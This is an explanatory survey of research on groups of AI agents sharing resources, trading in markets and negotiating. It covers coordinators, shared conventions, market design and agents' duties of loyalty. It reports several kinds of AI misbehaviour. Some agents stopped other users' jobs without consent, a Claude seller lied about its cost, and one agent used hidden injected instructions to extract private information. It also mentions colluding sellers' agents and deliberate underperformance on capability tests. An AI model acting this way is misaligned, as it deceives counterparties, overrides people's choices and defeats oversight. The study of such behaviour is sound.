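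The release queue shows the lack of priorities more directly. Four programmers each want a fix added to shared software before a deadline. In the hardest version, testing the fixes takes 130 minutes, but only 105 minutes of machine time remain. The best plan drops a formatting change and keeps the other three fixes, one of which closes a security hole. Every agent was instructed to release the most valuable set and let the least critical fix wait. Across the three scenarios, though, teams put the more valuable of two released fixes first only 19% to 49% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order and at least 97% for the coordinator. The queue was first come, first served, which favours whichever fix is ready soonest.

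Some agents imposed priorities on the others. On the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Sonnet 5 judged consent from the transcripts, and nobody compared its judgments with a person's. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. Stopping a job that is bound to fail saves tokens for one that can finish, but the user who loses the job has no say in the decision.

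Opus 5 also spread results more evenly among users than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models did. Paliskara and colleagues measured this with Jain's index, (Σ*x*)²/(*n*Σ*x*²), where *x* is the share of their own goal that each of *n* users achieves. With four users, the index is 1 if all achieve the same share and 0.25 if only one achieves anything. A higher index is not always better. The good plan for the four researchers scores about 0.5 because Omar and Rosa get nothing, but splitting the tokens equally would finish just 13 of Nadia's 40 tests.

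In the meals and trips, messages often arrived too late. In one scenario, four colleagues share a $92 dinner order. Darius, who has coeliac disease, has left a note asking for two gluten-free side dishes so that the others can eat properly. An agent received messages only after finishing its current turn, and by then it might have already placed the order. In at least 94% of completed orders and bookings, the agent that placed them either represented the person with the request or had been sent a message about it. But in only 47% to 67% could the agent see the request when it placed the order or booking. When it could, it respected the request 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% when it couldn't.

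Late information was a smaller problem for Opus 5 in the clinic. In one case, a man who takes a blood thinner calls to move next week's blood test. His daughter, calling a different agent about her inhaler, mentions that he has started an antibiotic, which means he needs the test today. When facts were scattered like this, at least one agent eventually had all of them for 80% of the patients Opus 5's teams missed. In most of the missed cases, the agents booked a later day, although the clinic's procedure was to move a routine appointment to make room for a patient with a more urgent need.

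### Supplying the missing convention

Agents can form priority rules by themselves, as they did in SCARCE with formal rounds of negotiation. Most of the remedies Paliskara and colleagues tested instead gave the agents a rule from outside. The table shows the results for the hardest version of the release queue, again as a percentage of the best plan.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
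| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Team without help | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a lead that has no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team told to agree on an order early | 81 | 58 |
| Team told the release manager's order | 97 | 67 |
| Team told the order and to drop the last fix | 83 | 95 |
| Team and lead told the order | 45 | 67 |
| Team and lead told the order, and lead drops the last fix | 95 | 96 |

Asking agents to agree on an order helped Opus 5 but hardly helped Sonnet 5. Giving them a set order helped both, although Sonnet 5 agents also needed to be told that the last fix was out. Having a lead did not make up for the lack of an order, and adding a lead sometimes made results much worse. The rows with a stated order come from only four or five runs each, so small differences between them mean little.

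A lead was more useful on the computing budget. The lead had no jobs of its own and either controlled everyone's jobs or only gave advice. Every version raised the score by 13 to 57 points, depending on the model and team size. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

In the clinic, the most effective remedy was a set of standing procedures that required agents to find urgent patients same-day appointments, act on what other callers said about a patient, and book the appointment before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% with Opus 5 and from 65.3% to 91.8% with Sonnet 5. The coordinators, which did not get these procedures, succeeded 84.3% and 74.2% of the time, respectively.

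Written rules did less for meals and trips. When house rules told agents not to change another person's items until that person's agent had agreed, teams respected the key request 58% of the time with Opus 5 and 61% with Sonnet 5, still well below the coordinators' rates. More than 90% of the harmful changes to other people's items still came before any message from the owner's agent. A software check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages worked better. When the researchers repeated failed Opus 5 runs with this check, 73% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they repeated them unchanged.

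*Global Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result for a team with a shared limit of 20 tool calls. The team exceeded the limit in all five runs, and it still did so in four out of five runs when the agents could see the exact count. A team whose agents know the limit can still exceed it if each agent leaves the saving to the others. The team never exceeded the limit when software refused the 21st call, and giving each role its own quota also worked.

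### When agents reason alike

A common order of priority helps when all agents should follow the same plan, but sometimes they need to make different choices, and copies of one model are poor at this. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) tested nine agents that each had one job and one last chance to submit it. Server A had room for six jobs and server B for two. Server A had just recovered from a failure, but an outdated status report still listed it as down. The researchers then showed every agent the same record of a job that had just succeeded on server A.

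Eight jobs finish if six or seven agents choose A and the rest choose B. If all nine choose A, only six finish and B is unused. An agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have a two-in-three chance of finishing its job there, but would be certain to finish it at B. Everyone choosing A is therefore unstable, unlike everyone using the same letter in the naming game.

Yet agents running on GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 chose A in 859 of 864 decisions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents instead sent 147 of 216 requests to B and completed an average of 4.88 jobs.

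The nine agents in a group ran on the same model, received the same prompt and could not see one another's choices. Each therefore had the same probability of choosing A, and reasoning that led one agent to a choice would probably lead the rest to it too. For example, all nine could avoid A because they expected it to be too crowded, and so crowd B. Identical agents in this position can do no better than choose at random with the right odds. If each picks A 74% of the time, an average of 7.4 jobs finish. Luna and Haiku agents did no better overall when told that nine of them were competing.

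Giving the agents different inputs helped. The researchers added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. The table shows the average number of jobs completed.

| Model | No number | Same number | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
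| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol and Gemini agents chose A about as often with different numbers as with a shared one, so the gain came from how the choices were spread within each group. In a separate test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 but chose it in 44 of 66 decisions when the number was higher. The number gave identical agents different roles, much as arrival order does for two cars at a narrow bridge. Haiku ignored the number, and Opus refused a third of the requests that included one. Haiku agents did spread out when an explicit rule told them to choose B if their number was below 0.22 and A otherwise, and they completed 7.46 jobs on average.

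Random numbers still leave the exact split to chance, so completing eight jobs every time requires someone to assign the places. Nothing was wasted when all the agents chose A if there were six jobs instead of nine, because A had room for everyone, or if the agents had one more round to try again.

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a simpler task. They asked 16 models, and people, to name things such as a city or a letter. When matching earned a reward, two copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for two people. When differing earned the reward, copies matched 27% of the time and people 4%. Pairing different models reduced agreement in both tasks. The similarity that helps agents settle on a name therefore makes it harder for them to choose differently when they need to.

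Separate agents can leave their own users worse off, and the loss can last. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly chose between two identical roads. When a daily tip named the road that had been less crowded, trips averaged 64 minutes. Adding a warning that many drivers might follow the tip sent about 96% of agents down the other road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. An agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip to about 26 minutes by switching alone, but the crowding lasted for all 100 rounds.

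Groups of 20 people who saw the same warning split almost evenly between the roads, perhaps because some habitually followed the warning and others went against it. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the emptier road. The people's trips averaged 44 minutes and the agents' averaged 80, so a traveller in such a group would have done better without an agent. The crowding depends on the model and its settings. GPT-5.4 mini crowded the roads less when it reasoned before answering, while GPT-6 Luna at its default setting crowded one road even without the warning.

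A model may also lose the advantage that made it popular as more agents use it. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides and rewarded those on the less crowded one. A single agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than ten running on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The advantage disappeared with two or three Pro agents, and with six, the Pro agents did worse than the others. Giving agents private random numbers did not restore the advantage. This was a small pilot with one pair of models.

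### Is a coordinator a fair comparison?

In Paliskara and colleagues' experiments, the coordinator did better partly because it had every user's request from the start and needed no messages. For the shared dinner, it read all four users' food and health notes, while each separate agent read only its own user's. The researchers also selected clinic scenarios in which a Sonnet 5 coordinator could succeed 80% of the time, but did not apply a similar test to teams.

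The comparison with the improved teams is unfair to the coordinator. Leads were told to put the budget where it did the most good, while the coordinator's request ended with "Do your best for everyone". A coordinator with the same instructions might have outperformed the teams again. The results show that a team can do well with a good rule, but not that it would do better than a coordinator that also had one.

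Users' different goals may not explain the whole gap either. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents with a shared goal did much worse together than one agent doing the same total work. Measuring how much competing interests hurt performance would also require comparing a team that serves one user with a team that serves several.

Still, on the computing budget, the coordinator beat the talking team in all 22 scenarios that could be scored for Opus 5 and in 18 to 22 of 25 for each of the other models, so its advantage does not depend on a few unusual scenarios. Assigning different values to the jobs while keeping their order of importance barely changed these counts.

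Serving several people at once is also difficult for a single agent. *Muses-Bench* tests single agents on handling conflicting instructions, protecting private information and arranging meetings for several users. The best model averaged 85.6%, but none exceeded 64.8% on arranging meetings. One model scored 99.6% on protecting privacy but only 60.1% on usefulness.

These experiments don't test whether competing principals would exaggerate the urgency of their jobs to a coordinator. Omar and Rosa admitted that their jobs could wait, so a coordinator that ranks jobs by value would give them nothing. The next time, they would have a reason to call everything urgent. Someone also has to own the coordinator, and a firm may not want to explain its priorities to an agent that a rival controls.

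Some tasks need much less disclosure. A scheduler can place the nine jobs knowing only how many are waiting and how much room each server has. Ezaki and colleagues suggest testing a coordinating AI against a simple scheduler given the same information, which would show whether the task needs an AI coordinator.

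## How do the rules of a market change what the agents settle on?

A market designer can influence conventions without controlling any of the agents. Agents already have common protocols for reaching tools, making payments and proving identity, but none of these determines who gets a scarce resource when several agents want it, as Aldridge (2026) points out in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey of trading rules. Whoever runs the market has to decide that, and can also decide what the agents know about one another, whether faster agents have an advantage, how much each agent can spend, who has an agent at all, and what happens by default.

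### What the agents know about each other

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents find better deals when they know more, using ten models in three kinds of market. Each agent knew its own values or costs. Depending on the condition, it learned nothing more about the others' values, received a coarse hint, or saw everyone's exact figures. In the main tests, all the agents in a market were copies of one model.

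One of the markets was a double auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each agent submitted a single price, without talking to the others or getting a second try. The market then cleared in three steps:

1. It ranked buyers' bids from highest to lowest and sellers' asking prices from lowest to highest.
2. It paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on.
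3. A pair traded at the midpoint of its two prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

The coarse hint was a ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost. The table shows what share of the maximum possible surplus the agents achieved.

| Model | With the order only | With exact values and costs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
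| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

Exact figures lowered the total for all ten models except Gemini 3.7 Flash. The right buyers and sellers were still paired. If every profitable pair had traded, each model would have achieved more than 99% of the possible surplus. Profitable pairs failed to trade because bids were too low and asking prices too high.

Suppose again that the bakery would pay up to £70 for a run and the driver would accept £50. If neither assistant knows the other side's limit, the bakery's might bid £63 and the driver's might ask £57, so they trade at £60. If both know the limits, the bakery's might bid £52 and the driver's might ask £68, so the run doesn't happen and the two sides lose the whole £20 surplus. When the limits are known exactly, the auction becomes much like the demand game, where incompatible claims prevent a deal. The losses were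 largest where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a wide gap between the two limits, which left more to fight over.

The same information can have the opposite effect when agents can reply to each other. In a second market, one buyer and one seller exchanged up to two, four or six messages about a price. The coarse hint revealed only whether a profitable price existed. With four messages, exact figures raised GPT-5.1's agreement rate from 70% to 93% but made the deals much more lopsided. Erdogan and colleagues scored each deal from 0, if one side took everything, to 1 for an equal split. The average score fell from 0.84, equivalent to a 70–30 split, to 0.24, equivalent to a 94–6 split. With six messages, exact figures improved the combined result for seven of the ten models, and longer conversations generally led to more even deals.

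In the third market, agents swapped goods, and a greedy offer can shrink the total there without ending the deal. Suppose agent A has two sacks of flour and one of sugar, while agent B has one of flour and two of sugar. The table uses values from one of the study's markets, where A values flour at 45 and sugar at 55, and B values flour at 95 and sugar at 5.

| Swap | A gains | B gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
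| Two flour for two sugar | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| One flour for two sugar | 65 | 85 | 150 |

If A knows only that B prefers flour, it can't tell whether B would accept two for one, but B's exact values would show A that B still gains, giving A good reason to ask. Giving agents exact values instead of the coarse hint cut GPT-6 Sol's share of the possible surplus from 97.7% to 90.8%, and its agents made more counter-offers of this kind. But Sonnet 5's share rose from 72.1% to 85.6% because its agents found better swaps. With ten goods instead of two, good swaps were harder to find, and exact values helped nine of the ten models.

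A designer therefore can't choose a disclosure rule without knowing which models will use the market, and those models change every few months. Hiding everything isn't safe either. In one negotiation, a Sonnet 5 seller with a cost of 22.4 falsely told a GPT-5.1 buyer that an offer of 25 was below its cost. The buyer believed it and eventually offered 26, close to its limit of 26.6. The seller refused, and both got nothing.

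One alternative is to give the exact figures to a mediator. Erdogan and colleagues had a third copy of the model propose a swap that would maximise the total, and both agents could privately accept or reject the swap. With exact values, the mediator came close to the best possible result for all four models tested, but direct negotiation worked better when the mediator had little information. The mediator received true values, but real principals might exaggerate theirs.

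Another option is to change the price rule so that traders gain nothing by exaggerating. According to Aldridge, the economist Preston McAfee designed a double auction that can drop the least valuable pair and use its prices for everyone else. Traders whose own bids don't set the price have no reason to shade them, whatever they know about the others. The auction loses at most one trade, usually one worth little. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some loss is unavoidable. When a buyer and a seller each have private values that could overlap, no trading rule can complete every worthwhile deal while also giving both a reason to be honest, leaving both willing to take part and needing no subsidy.

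Agents can also disclose one fact and keep the rest private. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that could let a buyer's agent prove it can afford an item without revealing its budget. This would help the buyers whose agents paid more after mentioning a generous budget. The method works for facts that someone can certify, such as a bank balance, but not for how much the buyer wants the item.

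### Whether speed pays

Most stock exchanges handle orders one at a time, and when two orders offer the same price, the earlier one trades first. Suppose a trader has a standing offer to sell a share for £10.00 when public news makes it worth £10.05. The trader rushes to cancel while others rush to buy, and a buyer who gets there first makes 5p. A firm with faster equipment wins these races until its rivals buy the same equipment, and then all of them have paid for it and none is ahead. Traders who post offers protect themselves by quoting slightly worse prices, so the race also costs ordinary investors money.

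*Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015. Unlike ordinary trading data, these messages included failed attempts, so the researchers could see who lost. Each share in the FTSE 100 index had about 537 races a day, roughly one a minute. The winner was typically 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead. An average race was worth about £2, but races made up about a fifth of trading volume. Six firms won 82% of them. The researchers estimated that removing the races would cut the cost of trading by 17%, and that about $5 billion a year was at stake in the world's stock markets.

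Cramton, Budish and Shim proposed a remedy in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then clear them all at one price. Five firms that wanted the £10.00 share would have to outbid one another, because arriving first would no longer help. Their bids would push the price towards £10.05, and the gain would go to the seller. A lead of 10 millionths of a second would matter only if the news came in the last 10 millionths of the interval, a 1 in 10,000 chance.

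Batch auctions also have drawbacks. Between auctions, nobody can trade, however urgent their need, and no new price appears. In *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026), Aldridge modelled three kinds of market and ranked those with hidden orders first, ordinary exchanges second and batch auctions last. The ranking assumes a moderate flow of traders and limits on how much their valuations differ. Aldridge is affiliated with a company developing a market with hidden orders.

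Evidence from Taiwan is more independent. The country's stock exchange switched from frequent batches to continuous trading in 2020, and Aldridge's survey reports that trading in small and medium-sized companies became easier and their prices more accurate. But faster traders took more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more. According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), major exchanges had not adopted frequent batch auctions, although some had tested related ideas.

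Speed can help an AI agent even if no rule rewards it. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which customers' assistants received proposals from businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, giving the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In many cases, assistants chose the second or third proposal less than 7% of the time. A business in such a market would gain more by buying a faster agent than by improving its offer.

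A platform could hold all the proposals for a minute and then deliver them together in random order. The assistants might still prefer the top of the list, but a business's position in search results mattered much less than its speed of reply, and a random order would share that advantage among the businesses. A short wait also does less harm here than on a stock exchange, since few delivery runs lose their value in a minute. A developer could get much of the same benefit by having the assistant wait for several proposals before choosing.

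### How much each agent can spend

Batches stop users from buying a speed advantage, but a richer user can still outbid everyone else. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to spend on shared resources, such as computing power or priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island's resources by auction, each starting with the same number of clamshells. The result passes Dworkin's envy test if nobody prefers someone else's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

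Suppose a bakery, a florist and a courier share 60 daytime hours and 60 night hours on a computer. The bakery values a daytime hour at £3 and a night hour at £1. The florist values every hour at £1. The courier values a daytime hour at £1 and a night hour at £1.50. Their agents bid with points that have no other use, and the price in points of each kind of hour rises until demand matches supply.

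| User | Equal points | Buys | Worth | Unequal points | Buys | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 100 | 40 day | £120 | 200 | 60 day | £180 |
| Florist | 100 | 20 day, 20 night | £40 | 50 | 30 night | £30 |
| Courier | 100 | 40 night | £60 | 50 | 30 night | £45 |

When each user has 100 points, every hour costs 2.5 points. Nobody envies anyone else, because each user could have bought any other user's hours. When users have unequal points, a daytime hour costs 3.33 points and a night hour costs 1.67. The florist and the courier would both rather have the bakery's 60 hours than their own 30.

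However, the unequal budgets produce a higher total, £255 instead of £220. The highest possible total is £270, which would require giving the bakery every daytime hour, the courier every night hour and the florist nothing. Economists call the gap between the highest possible total and the total under a fair division the price of fairness. Here it is £50 (£270 minus £220). Adding up the pounds assumes that a pound matters equally to all three users, which may not be true if one is much richer.

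A more serious objection, which Tomašev and colleagues raise themselves, is that more capable agents may bid better. Suppose everyone has 100 points, but the courier's weak assistant overlooks the night hours and spends everything on daytime ones. The extra demand leaves the courier with only 30 daytime hours, worth £30 instead of £60. The bakery also drops to 30 hours, while the florist gets all 60 night hours. The courier would now prefer the florist's hours to its own, so the result fails the envy test even though the budgets were equal.

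Equal budgets also require someone to decide who counts as a user. A person could invent a hundred identities to claim a hundred budgets, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human. One existing system scans people's irises, and another relies on people who already know one another. Neither system determines how large a hospital's budget should be compared with a single patient's. People who don't have an agent, or don't want one, would need another way to be represented. If users could buy the currency with ordinary money, richer users would regain their advantage, as they would if karma points were for sale.

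### Who has an agent, and how good it is

Giving everyone a capable baseline agent would address the courier's problem more directly. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists baseline services among the remedies that supporters of agent markets have proposed, but warns that a solution is unlikely to be easy.

The benefit of a free baseline agent depends on which kind of inequality it removes. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. A free agent fixes the first problem but does less about the second, because companies can still sell better reasoning, faster replies and access to more tools. In Anthropic's market for used belongings, Haiku would have made a respectable free agent, yet its users still got worse prices than people with Opus. A free agent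 doesn't fix the third problem, because a firm that runs a thousand agents can gather a thousand quotes while a family's one agent gathers a few.

Still, a baseline agent can be useful without matching the best agent. Sharp and colleagues note that where better models bring diminishing returns, a baseline may be good enough for most everyday tasks. It could also prevent mistakes such as exceeding the user's budget.

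The less obvious drawback is uniformity. If most people used the same free agent, that model's quirks could determine the conventions of the whole market, as a preference for the letter M did in the naming game. Its copies might also all crowd onto the same road or server. A public programme could reduce these risks by offering several models of similar quality.

A market could also use credentials to let agents deal only with others of similar ability. A testing body would sign a digital certificate of each agent's capability, and other agents would check the signature before negotiating. This could protect a weak agent from a strong one, but it also rules out good deals. Suppose the bakery has a premium agent and would pay up to £70. A driver with a basic agent would do the run for £50, and a driver with a premium agent would do it for £65. If the bakery may deal only with the second driver,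 the surplus falls from £20 to £5, and the first driver, whom the rule was meant to protect, loses the job.

Capability is also hard to put on one scale. An agent can reason well but reply slowly, or have access to better data than its rivals. A firm might even have its agent do badly on the test on purpose so that it could bargain against weaker agents.

Evenly matched models would not guarantee even deals either. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied bargaining in supply chains and found that the patience written into an agent's prompt had the strongest effect on how the two sides divided the surplus, accounting for 90% of the explained variation. This setting is easy to change and need not match the user's actual patience. A certificate for the model alone would not cover it, so a useful credential would have to include the prompt, but the firm could rewrite the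 prompt the next day.

### What happens if nobody chooses

A default rule can change the outcome without forbidding any alternative. If the platform in the booking game announces that the customer names the hour (procedure A) unless both sides agree otherwise, each assistant has good reason to expect the other to use A. Once each is more than 60% confident that the other will use A, both do best by using it too, so the platform doesn't need to enforce the rule.

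The default also decides who does better, since A favours the bakery and B favours the driver by the same amount. The total is the same either way, so the platform can't justify its choice by efficiency alone. It could instead publish a rule that uses A for even booking numbers and B for odd ones. This would divide the value as evenly as turn-taking does, and strangers could follow it too. Neither side could be allowed to influence the booking numbers.

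A default can affect how the surplus is split even if it doesn't look like a choice about fairness. For example, a booking app might let shops make an offer that drivers can only accept or decline. In the two-message version of the bargaining experiment, which has the same structure, GPT-5.1 sellers with exact information got 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer did. Allowing six messages narrowed the gap to 74.5% and 32.6%. It helped much less with Grok 4.7, whose sellers still got 98.7% when they opened and 17.4% when they didn't. A platform could choose at random who opens, but this would even out the advantage only over many deals, and each deal could still be very lopsided.

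Standard contracts work in a similar way. Suppose the platform's contract makes the driver bear the cost of cancelled runs. If one run in ten is cancelled at a cost of £20, this term saves the bakery an average of £2 a run. The price might rise from £60 to £62 to compensate the driver. But if both assistants treat the going rate of £60 as fixed, the driver loses that £2. The driver's assistant can ask for a different term, but the bakery's assistant may then choose a driver who accepts the standard one.

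A default works least well when someone gains by ignoring it. The best evidence that stated rules help comes from teams of agents releasing software fixes, which did much better once they knew the manager's order of priority, but those agents worked for colleagues rather than rivals. A recommended price can also help sellers coordinate at buyers' expense. If a platform that earned a commission on sales recommended £2.05 to the four shops in the pricing example, it would give them a price to settle on, to the detriment of shoppers.

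### Rules on top of the rules

Official rules don't stop agents from making their own. The agents that shared one machine traded places in a queue that was meant to rank them by bid. Aldridge cites simulated double auctions in which sellers' agents became more inclined to collude when they could talk to each other directly.

Private deals can give some agents an advantage even when all have equal budgets. Suppose the bakery's and the florist's agents each have 100 points, and the florist's agent promises the bakery's to buy only night hours in return for a later favour. With less competition for daytime hours, their price falls to 2 points, while the price of night hours rises to 3. The bakery gets 50 daytime hours instead of 40, and the florist gets 33 hours instead of 40 but is owed a favour. The courier's best purchase is now worth £50 instead of £60, but its agent sees only that night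 hours have become more expensive.

A market could ban private messages or erase agents' memories between auctions. Without memory, the florist's agent could not collect its favour, so it would have little reason to make the promise. But the same measures would prevent useful arrangements, such as two regular partners taking turns or an agent avoiding a driver who often cancels. They would also be hard to enforce outside the platform, where principals can keep their own records and agents can find other ways to talk.

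## Should an agent give ground for others, and who decides?

Agents still choose how hard to bargain, no matter how carefully a platform writes its rules. Most people would want an assistant that takes their side. But the usual terms in a market depend on how all the assistants behave, and if they all bargain hard, everyone can end up with less.

Suppose the bakery and the driver have a surplus of £20 to share on each run, and each can tell their assistant to bargain moderately or to press. The table shows their average gains in pounds, with the bakery's first, assuming three in ten deals collapse when both assistants press.

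| | Driver's assistant is moderate | Driver's assistant presses |
|---|---|---|
| **Bakery's assistant is moderate** | 10, 10 | 6, 14 |
| **Bakery's assistant presses** | 14, 6 | 7, 7 |

The bakery and the driver each gain more if their own assistant presses, whatever the other assistant does. If both assistants press, each owner gets £7 instead of £10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In a single deal, pressing is the only stable choice, so moderate terms can last only if the assistants meet repeatedly and each can respond in kind when the other presses.

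### How far should loyalty go?

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, which argues for people's right to use agents online, draws on the legal duties of loyalty, care and obedience that human agents owe their principals. An assistant that quietly lets the driver have an extra £2 is giving away the bakery owner's money, and the owner may be struggling too. The assistant usually can't tell which side needs the money more, and if it tried to find out, the other side would have a reason to plead poverty.

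Concessions also tend to go to whoever pushes hardest, who may not be the person who needs them most. In the table, a moderate assistant lets an opponent that presses take £14. If the opponent's owner sees this happen a few times, they will tell their assistant to keep pressing, so an agent with a reputation for yielding may invite harder bargaining.

A developer has a stronger reason to favour restraint than a user does. The bakery's owner controls only one assistant, but a developer whose model works for both sides controls both. If the developer trains the model to be moderate, each user gets £10 instead of £7, although neither would have chosen restraint on their own. The benefit lasts only while users stay with that model, since anyone who switches to a tougher one gets £14 at the other side's expense.

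Some duties to the other side don't depend on mutual benefit. If an owner isn't allowed to defraud a driver, delegating the negotiation to software doesn't make the fraud acceptable.

A lawyer must be loyal to the client but also has limited duties to the other side. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, the client decides whether to settle, and the lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of material fact to anyone else. But a lawyer who says a client won't accept less than £60, when the client would accept £50, ordinarily breaks no rule, because negotiators don't treat such statements as fact. The other side can expect some honesty but not a fair price. It can also hire its own lawyer and report a dishonest opposing lawyer to the body that licenses lawyers. A person dealing with someone else's AI agent may have no representative of their own and no such body to complain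 to.

### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, gives the most specific published rule on this. It distinguishes principals, for whom Claude acts, from other people whose interests still count. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party, but "without representing their interests". Claude should be courteous to the other party's agent as long as that agent is courteous too, but need not follow its instructions and may treat it with suspicion if it shows ill intent. This applies even if the other agent is a copy of Claude.

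Askell and Carlsmith set a stricter standard of honesty than the lawyers' rules do. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, even with a white lie, though it can stay silent. The bakery's assistant could refuse to reveal its £70 limit but could not claim that the limit was £55. The standard is strict partly because Claude talks to so many people that a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage trust in all the others.

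Anthropic acknowledges that written rules don't guarantee how an agent will behave. In one of the bargaining experiments on disclosure, a Claude Sonnet 5 seller rejected an offer, falsely claiming it was below cost.

The constitution's protections also depend on who counts as a principal. A shopper who types directly to a shop's Claude-based assistant is one of its users. The shop may therefore limit what the assistant does, but may not have it manipulate the shopper against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency. It is less clear how much of this would apply to a shopper who sends an agent instead, because in Anthropic's example of two agents negotiating for different people, the other side's agent is not a principal. The assistant would still owe the shopper honesty, but the shopper could lose some protection by delegating.

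OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) addresses a different danger, that a third party could mislead the assistant into pursuing the wrong objective, for example with malicious instructions hidden in a website. It tells the assistant to follow a chain of command, which protects the user but not the other side. The document also separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override. A duty to the other side would do little good as a default, because the principals with the most to gain from unfair terms would be the most likely to override it.

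Anthropic has consulted law firms about how a negotiator can pursue a client's interests and still respect a reasonable outcome, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026). One idea was for users to sign a document, like a power of attorney, that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Anthropic was also considering how often an agent should check with its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that the company was studying "negotiation norms" for models that deal with one another. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment.

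Some suspicion seems justified. According to Colliander, Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School ran more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, and one agent tried to trick its counterpart into revealing private information by hiding instructions in its messages. A signed mandate would make clear what the user had authorised, but it would not prevent this, and the driver would have no say in a document that only the bakery's owner signs.

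An agent that considers others may hurt its user only slightly in some markets. In Project Swap, Anthropic's book-trading experiment, half the agents had instructions to be ruthless and half to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus improved results six times as much. 凤凰网 reports that some of the cooperative agents accepted books lower on their users' lists so that everyone would get one. But people want different books, so one person can gain without another losing, whereas when two agents haggle over a price, one side's gain is the other's loss.

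### Generous agents and strict agents

An agent could also promote fairness by refusing unfair offers instead of making generous ones. Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, compared these approaches in a mathematical model of the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing.

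The model has 100 simulated people who offer either 50% or 10%, and another 100 who either accept any offer or insist on 50%. People tend to copy others in the same role who earn more, while AI agents never change their behaviour.

When people copied success only weakly, one strict AI receiver was enough to make both human proposers and human receivers fair. One generous AI proposer made human proposers fair, but only some of the human receivers became strict. When people almost always copied whoever earned more, AI proposers alone had no effect, but about 58 AI receivers still brought both groups to fair division. A mix of AI proposers and receivers also worked if it totaled about 58 agents.

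Strict receivers work better than generous proposers because they make low offers less profitable. A generous proposer doesn't change what stingy proposers earn. It also gives receivers no reason to reject low offers, since a receiver who accepts anything never earns less than one who insists on half.

However, the AI agents in this model have no principals. With a surplus of £20, a low offer gives the driver £2 and a fair one gives £10. If the driver's assistant refuses 40 low offers before the shops start making fair ones, the driver loses £80 and needs ten runs at the fair rate, each paying £8 more, to recover it. Every other driver then gets the fair rate too, including those whose assistants accepted every low offer. Each driver would therefore prefer that someone else's assistant refuse. The drivers could share the cost by all using strict assistants, but a competition authority might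 see that as price-fixing.

Song and colleagues found that a third kind of agent, a "discriminatory" proposer, did better still. It predicts what each receiver will accept, then offers 50% to those who would insist on it and 10% to everyone else. Receivers learn that they get more by holding out, so fairness spreads with fewer AI agents. The model assumes that the agent's predictions are always right and that receivers are free to hold out. But a driver who needs today's income may be unable to refuse any offer, so this agent would make that driver its lowest offer.

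No people took part in the study, and the model defines fairness as an equal split, a standard that real agents may not share.

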